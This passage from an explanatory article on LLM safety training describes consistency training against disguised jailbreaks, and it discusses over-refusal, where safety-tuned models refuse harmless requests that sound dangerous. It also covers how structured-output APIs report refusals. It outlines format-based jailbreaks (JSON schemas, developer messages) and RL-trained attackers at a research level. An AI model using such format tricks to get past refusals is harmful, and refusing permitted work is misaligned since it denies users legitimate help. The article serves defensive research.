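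The hierarchy also gives less protection when the attacker is the developer. Anyone who pays for direct access to a model can write the developer message and choose the schema. Only the provider's system message ranks above those instructions. If that message contains no safety policy, the model may have to rely on its safety training.

### The same refusal however the request is wrapped

Consistency training takes a more direct approach to the gap between plain and disguised requests. A model that already refuses a plain harmful request learns to respond in the same way when the request comes inside a role play or some other framing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* uses two copies of the same model for this. The student sees the disguised request and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, sees only the plain request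 and works out how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The penalty for each token is

*penalty = log p(token | disguised request, student) − log p(token | plain request, teacher)*

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. In an invented example, the student opens with "Sure", a word it gave a probability of 60%. The teacher, given the plain request, assigns that word 0.1%, so the penalty is log(0.6 / 0.001), or about 6.4. If the student opens with "I'm" at 30% and the teacher assigns that word 95%, the penalty is about −1.2. Training therefore makes "Sure" less likely and "I'm" more likely. The average penalty over the student's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher.

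The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with jailbreak versions, and tested them on 100 others. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitates refusals that the teacher wrote in advance:

| Model | ASR before training (%) | ASR after SFT (%) | ASR after consistency training on its own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 0 | 0 |
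| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 0 | 1 |

Both methods stopped nearly all of these fixed attacks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on about 97% of requests against the original models, but on 1% or less against the two Qwen models trained on their own answers. After SFT, they succeeded on about 12% of requests against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B. The paper's abstract implies an average of about 13% for SFT over the three models, but its results section reports 5%.

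SFT also cut gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while training on the model's own answers preserved much more of all three skills. The SFT model refused many more harmless requests too. A low attack success rate means little for a model in that state. The instruction-following test was IFEval, so in this case safety training with SFT had almost destroyed format compliance.

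The disguises in this experiment were not format demands, so the results don't show that the method would stop a JSON jailbreak. If it did, the model would probably refuse in prose, because the teacher is never given the JSON demand and would write an ordinary refusal. A developer who wanted formatted refusals could add an instruction for the teacher to decline in valid JSON, since the method allows the teacher extra instructions. In another experiment in the paper, the teacher was given a relevant safety fact that the student was not, and the student learned to mention such facts unprompted.

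Full consistency would be a mistake for harmless requests, because a demand for JSON should change the form of the answer. The training would therefore also need harmless requests with format demands, so that the model learns to let a format change how it answers but not whether it helps.

### Refusing too much

Most of these methods could make a model look safe by teaching it to refuse anything suspicious. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that the attacker had reworded to seem forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. In one task, the model must protect a secret PIN, and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. The researchers also trained a version without these tasks, which would have looked better on safety scores alone but was worse for most purposes. It averaged 97.4% on safety, compared with 95.7% for the version trained with them, but scored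 61.3% on helpfulness in the same kind of sensitive conversation, compared with 77.3%.

The wording of the refusals in the training data matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow it. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the content of the refusals. They then asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon:

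| Model and refusals in training | Harmless questions answered, two test sets (%) | Harmful requests answered, two test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statement and reasons | 39 and 41 | 2 and 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasons only | 71 and 60 | 2 and 6 |
| Mistral 7B, statement and reasons | 49 and 55 | 1 and 0 |
| Mistral 7B, reasons only | 75 and 77 | 4 and 6 |

Without the stock statement, the models answered far more harmless questions and only slightly more harmful ones. Their average vulnerability on four jailbreak benchmarks hardly changed. Moving the statement to the end of the refusal also helped, which suggests that a fixed opening makes a model more likely to react to alarming words instead of working out what the user wants.

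Kim and Kim's results are relevant to how developers write formatted refusals, although the study did not test formats. A JSON refusal can't begin with the usual stock apology in plain prose. But if every refusal in the training data were the same short object, such as one with the value "declined" in an "error" field, that object could become a new stock opening. Giving a specific reason in a text field might avoid this. In the same study, reasons that named the requested action led to fewer false refusals than general reasons did. Models also answered slightly more of the harmful requests, with Mistral answering 6% and 8% instead of 4% and 3%.

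### Refusals outside the schema

A formatted refusal can still cause trouble for the software that reads it. If a program copies the "email" field from the earlier example straight into a mailing system, the bank's customers might receive the refusal. A provider can avoid this by reporting refusals separately from the structured answer.

OpenAI's API has reported refusals separately from schema-formatted output since the company launched its schema feature. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a text field that lets a developer's program detect when the model has refused. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, explains that the field exists because a refusal may not fit the developer's schema.

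Anthropic marks refusals differently. According to its *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response has the value "refusal" in the field that records why the model stopped. The service still reports the request as successful, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. Anthropic also identifies the kind of policy involved. Its *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to retry refused requests on another model. The safety of an application that does this depends on both models. Anthropic no longer lets users combine a prefill with JSON output.

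There is less evidence about Google. A thread on its developer forum, *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null*, shows an ordinary reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash that contains only the answer and the speaker's role, with no refusal field. The reply came through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, so it doesn't show how Google's native interface reports a refusal.

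A separate refusal channel should raise *r*, the share of refusals that the format allows in the earlier calculation, to 100%. The model still has to use the channel, and Llama 3.1 8B rarely chose the option to refuse when the multiple-choice test offered one. GPT-4o's schema feature had a refusal field when Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked it, but the attack still worked, perhaps because the harmless prompt gave the model no reason to start refusing.

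A refusal field is also provided by the service rather than the model. People who run a downloaded model with their own decoder can leave the field out, and it doesn't apply when a user asks for JSON in an ordinary chat message, because there is no schema. In those cases the model has to refuse in the text itself, so refusals written in the requested format are still useful.

Developers who use refusal fields should also account for them in training. If the checker reads only the structured answer, it will treat a refusal in the separate field as an empty or invalid response and give it no reward. Training would then reward *F* alone again, even though the finished product has a place for refusals. Developers could fix this for harmful requests by counting a flagged refusal as meeting any format. For harmless requests, the model should lose the reward if it uses the field.

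In its guide, OpenAI recommends something similar for harmless input that doesn't fit a schema. The model always tries to fill in the requested fields, so it may invent data when the input is unrelated to them. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence instead. A model trained to respond this way to unsuitable input might do the same with harmful requests, but the developer couldn't tell from a blank field alone which kind of input had caused it.

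### Formats missing from the training data

Users can invent formats faster than developers can write safety examples for them, so these methods need to work beyond the formats in training. The evidence is mixed. SafeStyle did no harm in styles it had not trained on, and GPT-5-Mini's training on protecting simple rules carried over to following a safety policy. But the study of unfinished prompts showed that safety training can backfire on the kinds of unfinished prompts it doesn't cover.

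NVIDIA's schema tasks suggest a practical test, because JSON, YAML, XML, TOML and CSV can all hold much the same information. A developer could train a model on harmless tasks in all five formats but include refusals only in JSON and XML. Testing the model on harmful requests in the other three would show whether it had learned to refuse in any format or only in those two. The developer should count formatted refusals, plain refusals and harmful answers separately, and should also test all five formats with harmless requests that sound dangerous. CSV would be the hardest case, because a table of short values leaves little room to explain a refusal.
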